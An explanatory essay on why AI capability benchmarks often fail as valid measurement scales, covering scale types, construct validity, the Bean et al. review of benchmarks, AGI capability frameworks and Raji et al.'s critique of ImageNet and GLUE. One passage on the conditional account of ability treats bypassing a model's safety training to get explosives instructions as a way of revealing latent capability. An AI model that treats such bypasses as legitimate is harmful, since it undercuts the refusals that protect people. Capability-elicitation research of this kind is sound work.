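# The difficulty of building valid scales for AI capabilities, and the critiques of capability benchmarks

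## What it takes to measure a capability

An AI capability scale assigns a number to how much an AI system can do, such as how hard a mathematics problem it can solve or how large a program it can write unaided. These scales rest on test results. Researchers give AI systems a fixed set of problems, count the right answers and publish a ranking. The practice dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, needed to know whether the AI projects it was funding had made progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the agency stopped relying on grand promises and set concrete problems, with public data for building a solution and unseen data for judging it.

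Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues note in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). But few people outside research care about a test score for its own sake. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that ability determines whether it can file taxes, price insurance or teach children.

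### Sixty per cent and forty per cent

Suppose two models, A and B, take the same 100-problem mathematics test. A solves 60 problems and B solves 40. What can we conclude about their mathematical ability?

It is reasonable to conclude from a higher score that A is better at mathematics than B if the test has enough problems and a fair mix of them. With 100 problems, a gap of 20 points is nearly three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so luck is an unlikely explanation. On a test of ten problems, a result of six against four is a gap of less than one standard error, which is very weak evidence. The mix matters because if B is strong in geometry and the test has almost none, a different test could reverse the order.

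The claim that A is "1.5 times as good" as B is much less robust than the claim that A is better. If 30 of the problems were easy enough for both models to solve, removing them would leave A with 30 right out of 70 (43%) and B with 10 (14%), so A would look three times as good. Restoring them and adding another 100 easy problems that both models solve would change the scores to 80% and 70%, a ratio of 1.14. A stays ahead in both cases, but the ratio varies between 1.14 and 3 and the gap between 10 and 29 percentage points, even though neither model has changed.

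Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a system scoring 80% on a test is probably better than one scoring 50%, but neither may be any good if the problems were trivial. Two systems that both score 99% may also differ greatly in ability if the test has too few hard problems to separate them.

There is evidence that models' rankings hold up on new data better than their scores do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which computer-vision researchers competed through the 2010s. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set using the original procedure and ran well-known models on the new pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. Another team compared 16 models on ImageNet and on other sets of pictures and found nearly the same order each time. These systems were built for one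 task and tested on close variants of it. It is less clear whether rankings hold up as well for general-purpose systems across different kinds of tests.

### The terms

A *system* is the model being tested, together with the tools, instructions and software it runs with. A language model with a calculator is a different system from the same model without one, and may well score differently. An *item* is a single question or task, such as one of the 100 problems. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items plus a rule for scoring them, shared so that laboratories can compare results.

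*Performance* is what a system did on particular items under particular conditions. Burden gives it a simple notation. Write R(π, μ) for the numerical result when system π attempts item μ. AI systems often respond differently from one attempt to the next, so the performance of π on μ is the expected value of that result:

ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]

If a system solves a certain maze on seven attempts out of ten, the estimate of ψ for that maze is 0.7. A *capability* is what the system can do across a range of items and conditions. It isn't a term in the formula, so an evaluator has to infer it from many values of ψ. In Burden's maze example, a report on performance would give the percentage of mazes solved, while a report on capability might give the largest maze the system can reliably solve. Replacing half the mazes with smaller ones would raise the percentage but leave the size limit unchanged.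 To report capability this way, however, the tester must know what makes a maze hard, and most of the abilities people ask about have no measure of difficulty as convenient as width and height.

A *construct* is an abstract quality that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast it with a criterion, which a tester can observe directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a certain textbook.

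*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If a model scores 60% on a test on Monday and 35% on Tuesday, with only the order of the questions changed, the test is unreliable for that model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, cite work in which reversing the order of a personality questionnaire, a change people would barely notice, substantially altered a language model's answers. Reliability also presumes that the system being tested stays the same between measurements, but Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI systems can change internally in ways an observer does not see.

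*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test's scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure and support the claims people make from them. A mathematics test written in long, tangled English may partly test reading, in which case its validity as a measure of mathematics is low even if its scores are consistent. A test can easily be perfectly reliable without being valid. Poldrack (2020), in *Working with Data*, imagines recoding every answer on a personality test to the same number, so that the result never varies but has nothing to do with anyone's personality. A model that does well on a valid test of intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a high score on an invalid one may be irrelevant or even misleading.

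### What kind of scale

The problem with "1.5 times as good" is old. In the 1930s, a 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, without reaching agreement. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose scale of loudness was the committee's main example, replied with *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He proposed asking what kind of scale something produces instead of whether it counts as measurement. The kind depends on how far one can alter the numbers before the scale stops being useful.

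Temperature illustrates the difference between ordinal, interval and ratio scales. Someone who sorts bowls of water by touch gets an *ordinal* scale, which records only their order, so the labels 1, 2, 3 would work as well as 1, 5, 90. Celsius is an *interval* scale, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in temperature. The steps from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are equal, and they are still equal in Fahrenheit (50 to 68 and 68 to 86). The zero on both scales is a convention, so 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the ratio of the same two temperatures is 1.36. Kelvin is a *ratio* scale, with a true zero, so the ratio it gives, about 1.035, is physically meaningful.

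Everyday claims about AI differ in the scale they need.

| Scale | Changes that do no harm | Temperature | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Sorting by touch | "A is better than B" |
| Interval | A new unit and a new zero (x′ = ax + b) | Celsius, Fahrenheit | "Progress is speeding up" |
| Ratio | A new unit only (x′ = ax) | Kelvin | "Ten times more capable" |

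Claims about the pace of progress cause the most trouble in practice, because they sound modest. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 50%, 75% and 90% on a benchmark. The gains are 25 points and 15 points, so progress is slowing. Measured as right answers per wrong answer, the same results are 1, 3 and 9. The gains are then 2 and 6, so progress is speeding up. The logarithms of those ratios rise in equal steps, so on that scale progress is steady. All three versions use the same data and put the models in the same order. Choosing one curve as the true one requires a reason, from outside the scores, for treating its unit as the unit of ability.

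A ratio claim also needs a true zero. A score of zero on a hard test seldom means no ability, since an easier test would usually detect some. Stevens thought psychologists could leave the zero of intelligence undefined, which is fine as long as they don't claim that one person is twice as intelligent as another.

Test scores are easy to misread because, as counts, they have a true zero. Sixty right answers are 1.5 times as many as forty, but they don't necessarily show 1.5 times the ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later version of Stevens's classification of scales, which lists raw scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals.

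Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's scheme as a guide for designing statistical software and say that it ignores decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself was less strict than some of his followers. He granted that averaging ordinal scores is often fruitful and asked only for caution about the conclusions. The example of the three curves, however, does not depend on rules about permitted statistics. If someone can reverse a conclusion about the models by re-expressing the scores in an equally defensible way, the scores do not support that conclusion.

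### From the score to what people care about

A capability claim normally rests on two inferences. The first is from a score to the quality tested, such as from 60 right answers to skill at competition mathematics. It fails if the model saw the answers during training or if the answer key is wrong. The second is from that quality to what people care about, such as whether an engineering firm can trust the system to check its calculations. This inference can fail even when the test is flawless, because a system may excel at competition problems and still not notice that a client has mixed up metres and feet.

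A claim about an AI system needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was tested. Salaudeen and colleagues consider a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. They argue that it is a fairly short step to conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but a long one to conclude that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The first step may be longer than they suggest, since Olympiad problems do not require university mathematics, but a tester could check that claim in an afternoon by asking the system the textbook questions. No such check exists for the claim about expert-level reasoning. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) uses the comparison to advise policymakers to establish what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two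 match.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general form of an inference from measurements as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yield an inference I. If the test items are independent of the model, drawn at random from one source, and numerous enough, one can safely infer that the model will do about as well on new items of the same kind. Extending that inference to other benchmarks, to the task in general, or to a decision about using the model adds assumptions at each step that no number of items can justify.

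Scores can rank systems by usefulness more easily than they can show how much more useful one system is than another. If ability goes up whenever the score goes up, and usefulness goes up whenever ability does, the system with the higher score is more useful. For differences in score to be proportional to differences in usefulness, both relationships would have to be linear, and there is little reason to expect that. A tax program that gets 95% of returns right may be unsellable, and most of its value may lie in the last few percentage points. A program that looks for proofs of open conjectures could be very valuable even if it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, provided its proofs are easy to check.

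### Construct validity in psychology

Psychologists met the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Testers already knew two kinds of check. They could compare scores with an outside measure, such as later success in a job, or show that the items were a proper sample of some agreed body of material. Neither check is enough for a quality like anxiety, which has no agreed outside measure or list of contents. The committee's chief innovation was the term "construct validity". Cronbach and Meehl, who both worked on the idea, set out what it involves in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

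They proposed using several kinds of evidence to work out what a test measures. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X could therefore measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The investigator then finds that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition unlikely. No single correlation establishes what X measures, and later findings can lower the investigator's confidence in the interpretation.

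Several of their other examples apply to AI almost unchanged. If people fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score means something other than a lack of mathematical ability. If coaching raises test scores but doesn't improve schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. The same objection applies to a model's benchmark scores when its developer has tuned it to the benchmark.

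Cronbach and Meehl used the history of temperature measurement as an example. People first judged heat by touch. They accepted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch, and then it proved to be the better instrument, because observers agreed on the readings and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same mark. Finally, the kinetic theory of gases explained why mercury expands with heat, and people stopped treating touch as the standard. A measure can therefore start from a crude standard and end up correcting it. AI testing has equivalents of touch and the mercury column, but it does not yet have a theory that would define the unit.

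Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute *of people*, and evidence that a test works on people is weak evidence that it works on anything else. Burden imagines giving a good written intelligence test to a dog. The dog would score zero, although dogs plainly have some intelligence. Wang and colleagues add that quick responses go with high ability in humans, whereas smaller AI models are typically faster than larger ones. Evaluators therefore have to gather new evidence that a test works on AI systems.

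### The steps of building a scale

Measuring a capability starts with defining it, a step that machine-learning researchers tend to skip, according to *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024). The builder of the scale then chooses tasks to represent the capability, the step at which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues aimed their critique of "general" benchmarks. Next, the builder runs the systems under stated conditions, scores the answers, and decides what one success or failure is evidence of. To estimate ability from the results, the builder can take an average or relate success to the difficulty of the items, as José Hernández-Orallo has urged and as the statistical models known as item response theory do. The scale also needs a unit, such as the time a human needs for the same task, a common index fitted to many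 benchmarks, or ratings of what each task demands. The builder then checks the numbers against evidence from outside the test. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) begins with validity and ends with what happens once a benchmark becomes a target for developers. Because of that problem, the checking has to continue for as long as the scale is in use.

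## Defining the capability before testing it

A test of "reasoning" might contain logic puzzles, school algebra or questions about what a character in a story believes. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the builder of a scale has to decide before testing which of them count as reasoning. Otherwise, no result can be evidence against the claim that a model can reason, because if the model fails the puzzles, its developer can say that solving puzzles was never part of the definition.

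### How often benchmark authors define their target

In November 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues published *Measuring what Matters*, a review of how benchmark authors handle this step and the ones after it. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing through 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

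Most authors (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested because the term, typically one like "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 41% of all the benchmarks therefore have a stated and widely accepted definition. Just over half of authors (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

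These shares are rough. Two reviewers each read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release outside conferences. A missing definition does not make a score wrong, but it leaves readers to guess what the score measures.

The review ends in eight recommendations, which Bean and colleagues try out on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems.

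| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Names both the ability (informal reasoning) and the task (arithmetic word problems), but does not separate reading from logic |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Its authors gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark does not require one |
| Choose representative items | Varied problems, checked by people; no reworded versions |
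| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not arise, since the problems are new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret reserve of problems; models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample, repeated runs, standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Not done |
| Justify validity | Explains how it improves on older problem sets, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

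They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. Reading its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning" creates a problem of definition, which better test questions would not fix.

### What it means to say that a model can do something

Even a precise definition of a task doesn't settle what it means for a model to be able to do it. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of algebra problems when given only the questions, and 90% when the prompt also tells it to work step by step. Whether the model can do algebra depends on which prompt is used to judge it.

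One approach is to average. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present in a model M if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where m is the score on question q with prompt p, the average runs over both questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline that the model has to beat clearly. The result must also survive small changes of wording. If the tester uses nine bare prompts and one step-by-step prompt, the algebra model averages 27%. With five of each it averages 55%. If the bar is 50%, the verdict depends on the tester's mix of prompts, which is an odd thing for an ability to depend on.

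An average score also doesn't show how successes are distributed across problems. A model that scores 60% may solve six problems in ten every time and never solve the rest, or it may have a 60% chance of solving each one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets a threshold for each problem separately, so that a lucky guess does not count as reliable ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar items, because a single failure may come from an ambiguous question or from software that misread the answer.

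Philosophers have long analysed human ability with a conditional: a woman can swim if she would swim were she to try, so she can swim even while she is sitting on the beach. Some philosophers have applied this idea to AI models. On their account, a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions (a prompt, a way of sampling its answers) under which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

A model is "trying" to do a task, in the sense used here, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at the task, whether or not the model has intentions. A tester can check this by changing the question. If the model is solving 3x + 5 = 20, changing the 20 to 26 should change its answer from 5 to 7, but rewording the request should not change the answer. The tester discards outputs that fail this check, repeats the test under several sets of conditions, and looks at whether the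 model reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set.

By this standard, the algebra model can do algebra if its successes with the step-by-step prompt pass the check. Successes with a prompt that gave away the answer would fail, because the output would stay the same when the equation changed. The account also explains refusals. A model whose safety training makes it refuse questions about explosives will score close to zero on a test of them, but if it gives accurate instructions whenever someone bypasses that training, it still has the ability and has only stopped trying to answer.

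The conditional account also changes how to compare models. Suppose a second model scores 70% with either prompt. It beats the first model by 50 points with the bare prompt but loses by 20 with the step-by-step prompt. Giving every model the same prompt may handicap one of them, even though it looks fair, so the account supports finding the best conditions for each.

If safety training worked so well that no prompt could make a model try a task, it would seem strange to say the model could still do the task just because it would succeed if it tried. Similarly, a person might dance well if she tried, but be too nervous to try. A common solution is to count something as a capability only if the attempt is practically available, which for a language model could mean that the relevant outputs have a reasonable probability.

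In practice, the claim that "there is some set of conditions" under which a model succeeds is easy to prove and nearly impossible to disprove. One successful prompt establishes the ability, but even after a thousand failures, the next prompt might work. A tester's finding that a model cannot do something therefore depends on how hard she looked, and she should disclose this. Discarding outputs in which the model does not appear to try is also risky. If it appears to try on only 5% of the questions, its success on those tells us little about the rest.

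The check is of limited use for translation, because a tester can change little in the input without changing the task. A tester also cannot use behaviour to distinguish two abilities that would always produce the same outputs.

A customer who doesn't know the good prompt will get the 20% performance. The conditional account suits questions about what a model could be made to do, including dangerous things. For a product, the relevant ability is narrower: what the model can do with the prompts users actually write.

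### When the system has tools

Tools make this difficulty worse, because whether a model "can multiply" may depend on whether it has a calculator.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and results for the bare model would not show how the product behaves. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) But they acknowledge that the model will then seem more intelligent whenever someone improves the software around it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, a test of memory for historical events measures the ability to search if the system has web access. They argue that, at a minimum, the humans in the comparison group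 should have the same tools.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) are more suspicious of such workarounds in *A Definition of AGI*. They call them "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. Web search, for example, can hide a model's unreliable recall of its training and its lack of lasting memory of its own experience. A model that can take in a very long text at once may also seem to remember a project, even though someone has to supply the documents again each time.

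Which definition is right depends on the use. An employer who wants the date of a treaty does not care whether the system remembered it or looked it up. The difference should matter to someone forecasting how the system will handle a month-long project whose details are mostly not on any website. In either case, a definition is incomplete if it omits which tools the system may use.

### Three lists of capabilities

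Builders of a general scale need a list of capabilities to cover. Hendrycks and colleagues take theirs from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the theory's three layers: general intelligence at the top, then broad abilities such as memory and processing speed, then dozens of narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities, give each a weight of 10%, and define AGI as a score of 100%.

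In June 2025, the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators, nine five-level scales covering abilities from language to robotic intelligence. Level 5 means full human equivalence. Ideally, formal tests would support every level, but the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that many areas have no such tests, so experts fill the gaps with their own judgement. Burnell and colleagues propose eight basic faculties, such as attention, learning and reasoning, and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition.

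| | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human yardstick | A well-educated adult | Full human ability at level 5 | A broad sample of adults who finished secondary school |
| Form of the result | A percentage, plus a profile | A level from 1 to 5 on each scale | A percentile for each faculty |
| Who decides the score | Anyone, using the task descriptions | A group of experts | Testers, with an independent audit |
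| Published results | GPT-4 27%, GPT-5 57% | Levels 2 to 3 | Hypothetical examples only |

The numbers in the bottom row can be misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storage, but its total of 57% does not show this. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow different graders to reach different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that their definition never states whether performing when prompted is enough, so the question about the algebra model is still open under that definition.

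The OECD's levels describe the state of the art in each area, and no single system necessarily has all of them. Experts settled the ratings in November 2024, so they are now two years old. Some of the scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 on one may not be equivalent to a 3 on another. Google DeepMind's framework is the most careful about human comparisons, but good tests are still largely missing for several of its faculties, including attention and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking).

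### What carries over from human psychology

Human categories have advantages. People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to test them. The OECD adds that human abilities stay relatively fixed while AI changes, and that policymakers can understand nine abilities more easily than thousands of work tasks. Such a list also helps researchers notice what benchmarks neglect. If they test mostly mathematics and coding, they might overlook that their models retain nothing from one conversation to the next.

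The weakness is that the categories describe how people differ from one another. Psychologists group two skills under one ability because people who are good at the first tend to be good at the second, but language models may not show the same pattern. The ADeLe scales, which rate the demands of tasks, use a rather different list of categories.

Speed is a category that transfers badly from people to AI models. In people, it reflects something about the mind, but a model's speed depends on its chips and network connection as well as on how it approaches a problem, so a company could raise its model's score by buying better hardware, without changing any answers. Burnell and colleagues therefore leave speed off their list of faculties and recommend measuring it alongside each of them. Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of the AGI score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 3 of the 10 points, for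 reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and none for tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a mouse pointer. Without the speed category, GPT-5 would score 60% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 would stay at 27%.

The human concept of memory applies only partly to AI systems. Burnell and colleagues avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term because that division describes mechanisms in the human brain. Instead, they ask how well a system keeps track of information over time. The concept of reading is also hard to apply, since people take in text through their eyes or fingertips, while language models receive it directly. Some systems can also perceive by laser ranging, which a list of human abilities would leave out.

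### From "reasoning" to a testable definition

The frameworks define reasoning differently. Burnell and colleagues define it as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles, and they classify planning under executive functions instead. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as solving novel problems that learned habits alone cannot solve. They divide it into deduction (2 points), induction (4), theory of mind, or working out what others believe (2), planning (1) and adapting to unstated rules (1). A model that became better at planning trips would improve at reasoning only under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

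A tester could start by choosing one part, such as deduction: working out what follows from stated premises. The next decision is what to exclude. Factual knowledge should not help, so the problems can use invented words:

*Every blick is a dax. No dax is a wug. Fep is a blick. Is Fep a wug?*

The answer is no. It should change to yes if the second premise becomes "Every dax is a wug", and to "cannot tell" if it becomes "Some daxes are wugs". Replacing "blick" with another invented word should not change the answer. These variations test whether the model is following the premises or reproducing a familiar pattern.

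The tester then fixes the conditions and the standard of success. Guessing among three possible answers gives about 33% accuracy, so the threshold has to be well above that. A workable definition might read: *the system, without tools and using the best of five prompts chosen in advance on separate problems, correctly answers at least 90% of new problems that require a chain of n deductions.* The tester reports the largest n for which the system meets this standard at that length and every shorter one. A tester with a different purpose might require 99% instead of 90%, but either threshold gives a claim that others can check and could show to be false.

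Allowing tools would change what the test measures. A system that could run a logic program might handle chains of a thousand deductions, and its score would then depend mainly on how well it translated English sentences into formal logic. Even without tools, success on long chains would not show that a system could find the flaw in a contract, because much of that task is deciding which premises matter.

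## Choosing tasks that stand for the capability

A definition as narrow as "chains of *n* deductions about invented words" almost determines the test, since a simple program can generate such problems. Most abilities people ask about are far broader. Nobody can list everything that "understanding language" or "recognising objects" includes, so test builders have to pick some tasks and hope they stand for the rest.

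Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that the tasks in the best-known benchmarks of their time were poor stand-ins for the capabilities they were meant to measure, and that no set of tasks could stand for general ability well. The title comes from a 1974 *Sesame Street* storybook in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include one for things you find on a wall, a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. When Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

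Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark contains only particular items that particular people collected, while the ability in its title has no such limits, and that adding more items would not solve this. They accept that benchmarks are useful, but object to treating a high score as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. They consider this a failure of construct validity.

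### From speech recognition to "general" benchmarks

In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted the common task framework, in which competitors attempt the same task using public training data and a referee scores their programs on unseen test data. Its main promoters were Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech-to-text benchmark, in 1987, showed that state-of-the-art AI did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. The framework also sped up research, because people who used to get results twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

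The early tasks were practical and narrow, such as turning recorded speech into text. One can judge the validity of such a test by checking whether its recordings resemble those the program will have to handle. Raji and colleagues argue that later benchmark builders kept the competition and the referee but gave up the narrow task.

Their two main cases are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks from 2019. ImageNet had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many pictures as earlier popular collections, and its creators claimed "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, were presented by their creators as a way to evaluate progress towards general-purpose language understanding.

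### How the tasks got in

From what Raji and colleagues find, the tasks in these benchmarks seem to have been chosen because they were easy to get. If the benchmarks were tests of a general ability, one would expect their builders to have derived the tasks from a theory of that ability.

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for other purposes. WordNet arranges nouns in a tree, so that a husky is a kind of working dog and a dog is a kind of carnivore. ImageNet used 12 branches, including mammals, vehicles, furniture and flowers. Its builders adopted the tree with little thought about which words made sense as labels for pictures, and other researchers later found slurs among the categories for people.

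The competition version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that 120 of them are dog breeds, which the organisers included to make the test harder. If each category counts equally, a model that improves from 50% to 100% on dog breeds gains six percentage points overall. A reader of the leaderboard would interpret those six points as a general improvement in vision.

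GLUE started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. It excluded tasks with licensing problems or awkward formats, and tasks on which models already did too well to leave room for improvement, before applying some broader criteria. Eight or nine tasks remained, depending on how one counts: two about single sentences, two about whether sentences have similar meanings, and at least four about what follows from a text. Excluding easy tasks is sensible if the aim is to stimulate research, but it also means that scores were low partly because the tasks were chosen to be difficult. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much language the models of 2019 could handle.

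Raji and colleagues object that the surviving tasks do not map out the skills that understanding requires. They find that the tasks do not explore pragmatics (what speakers mean beyond their literal words) or treat negation properly. GLUE also mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. For example, judging whether "Ann boiled the eggs for an hour" implies that the eggs were hard requires knowing that long boiling hardens eggs. Knowledge of grammar carries over from one text to the next, but the range of facts a text may require is unlimited.

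This part of the critique is not very controversial. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) also write in *fairness and machine learning* that dataset creation follows no clear theoretical framework, even though Hardt is the best-known defender of benchmarks.

### Whose pictures and whose language

An analysis cited by Raji and colleagues found that 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and more than 60% from a small group of Western countries. China supplied 1% and India 1.2%, although more than a third of the world's people live in those two countries. ImageNet's creators had tried to avoid this imbalance by translating their searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Another team found that searching in Hindi would have produced a very different collection, with different kinds of weddings and different-looking spices.

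On a test set with that mix, a model that failed on every picture from India would lose at most 1.2 points. Its overall accuracy could still be excellent, and an Indian customer could not tell from the score that the product was useless to her. GLUE is similarly limited because all its tasks are in English, although its name refers to language in general.

Every dataset draws on particular sources, and builders do nothing wrong by naming them. Raji and colleagues think the word "general" discourages builders from doing so, because admitting that a collection is mostly American undermines the claim that it covers the world.

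### What leaderboards do

Once researchers accept a benchmark as the measure of progress, they choose their projects by it. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching deep trees of possible moves, because this won games, and to neglect other approaches. ImageNet and GLUE similarly helped establish large neural networks. Raji and colleagues worry that researchers make small improvements to a score without asking whether the problem matters.

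Companies also use the scores in marketing. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". The Chinese company Baidu went further and cheated on ImageNet. (How developers game benchmarks and what can be done about it is a problem for the maintenance of a scale.)

In 2012 the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, observed that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, using two popular datasets, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. She added that the same accuracy means different things on different tasks. 80% may be enough for sorting irises, but someone who wants to eat a mushroom may need 99% or more.

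Suppose one program correctly identifies 99% of irises and 80% of mushrooms, and another does the reverse. Both average 89.5%. A botanist might be happy with either, but a forager who relied on the first would misjudge one mushroom in five. The average gives the two tasks equal weight, and nothing in the data justifies that weighting.

### What the argument establishes

Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet and GLUE do not support the conclusions people drew from them. They also make a separate, more ambitious claim that no dataset can measure a general ability, writing that "the imagined artifact of the 'general' benchmark does not actually exist".

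They make a strong case for the modest claim that inferring general language understanding from GLUE requires assuming that its tasks represent the whole ability. The way those tasks were chosen gives no reason to believe they do.

The better argument for the ambitious claim is that the target capability is vague, not that datasets are finite. A test only has to be a good sample, whereas Grover's museum is absurd because it claims to be a complete catalogue. A poll of 1,000 people can measure the opinion of a country of 300 million to within about three percentage points. It works because the pollster knows who the country's adults are and can draw from them at random. There is no such list of all the tasks that involve understanding language, and no agreement on how much a sonnet should count compared with a tax form. Freiesleben and Zezulka read the claim in roughly this way, as saying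 that a benchmark can only represent a well-specified task.

Even a vague target might be measurable if success on very different tasks depended on the same underlying ability, just as a thermometer can measure the temperature of a well-stirred bath from any spot. If systems that do well on some language tasks also do well on nearly all the others, then even an odd selection of tasks would give a fair idea of performance across all of them. Whether they do is an empirical question about how scores on different tasks correlate. Raji and colleagues say a lot about where the items came from but offer little evidence on this question, so their ambitious claim remains unproven, although the burden of proof is still on whoever calls a benchmark general.

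### Scores fell and rankings held

Researchers can also test how much the selection of items matters by changing it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding the test set. They took 10,000 new pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, paid online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions, and ran more than 60 existing models on the new set.

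The previously top-ranked model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed. The former leader dropped to third, the fourth-ranked model rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

The newest models lost slightly less on the new test pictures than the old models did, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had tuned their models to the old pictures over the years, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that scores fell because the new pictures were a little harder, though they cannot exclude that tuning had inflated all the old scores by a similar amount.

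They then showed that a small change in how pictures are selected can make them harder to classify. At least ten workers had looked at each candidate picture, and the team knew what share of the workers agreed that it showed the intended category. They built three test sets, each with a different rule about that share.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
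|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from the same pool, and the team removed wrong labels by hand. Yet the choice of rule changed the average score by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the worst and best networks of the years after AlexNet. A result such as "this model recognises 80% of objects" therefore depends as much on a detail of data cleaning as on the model.

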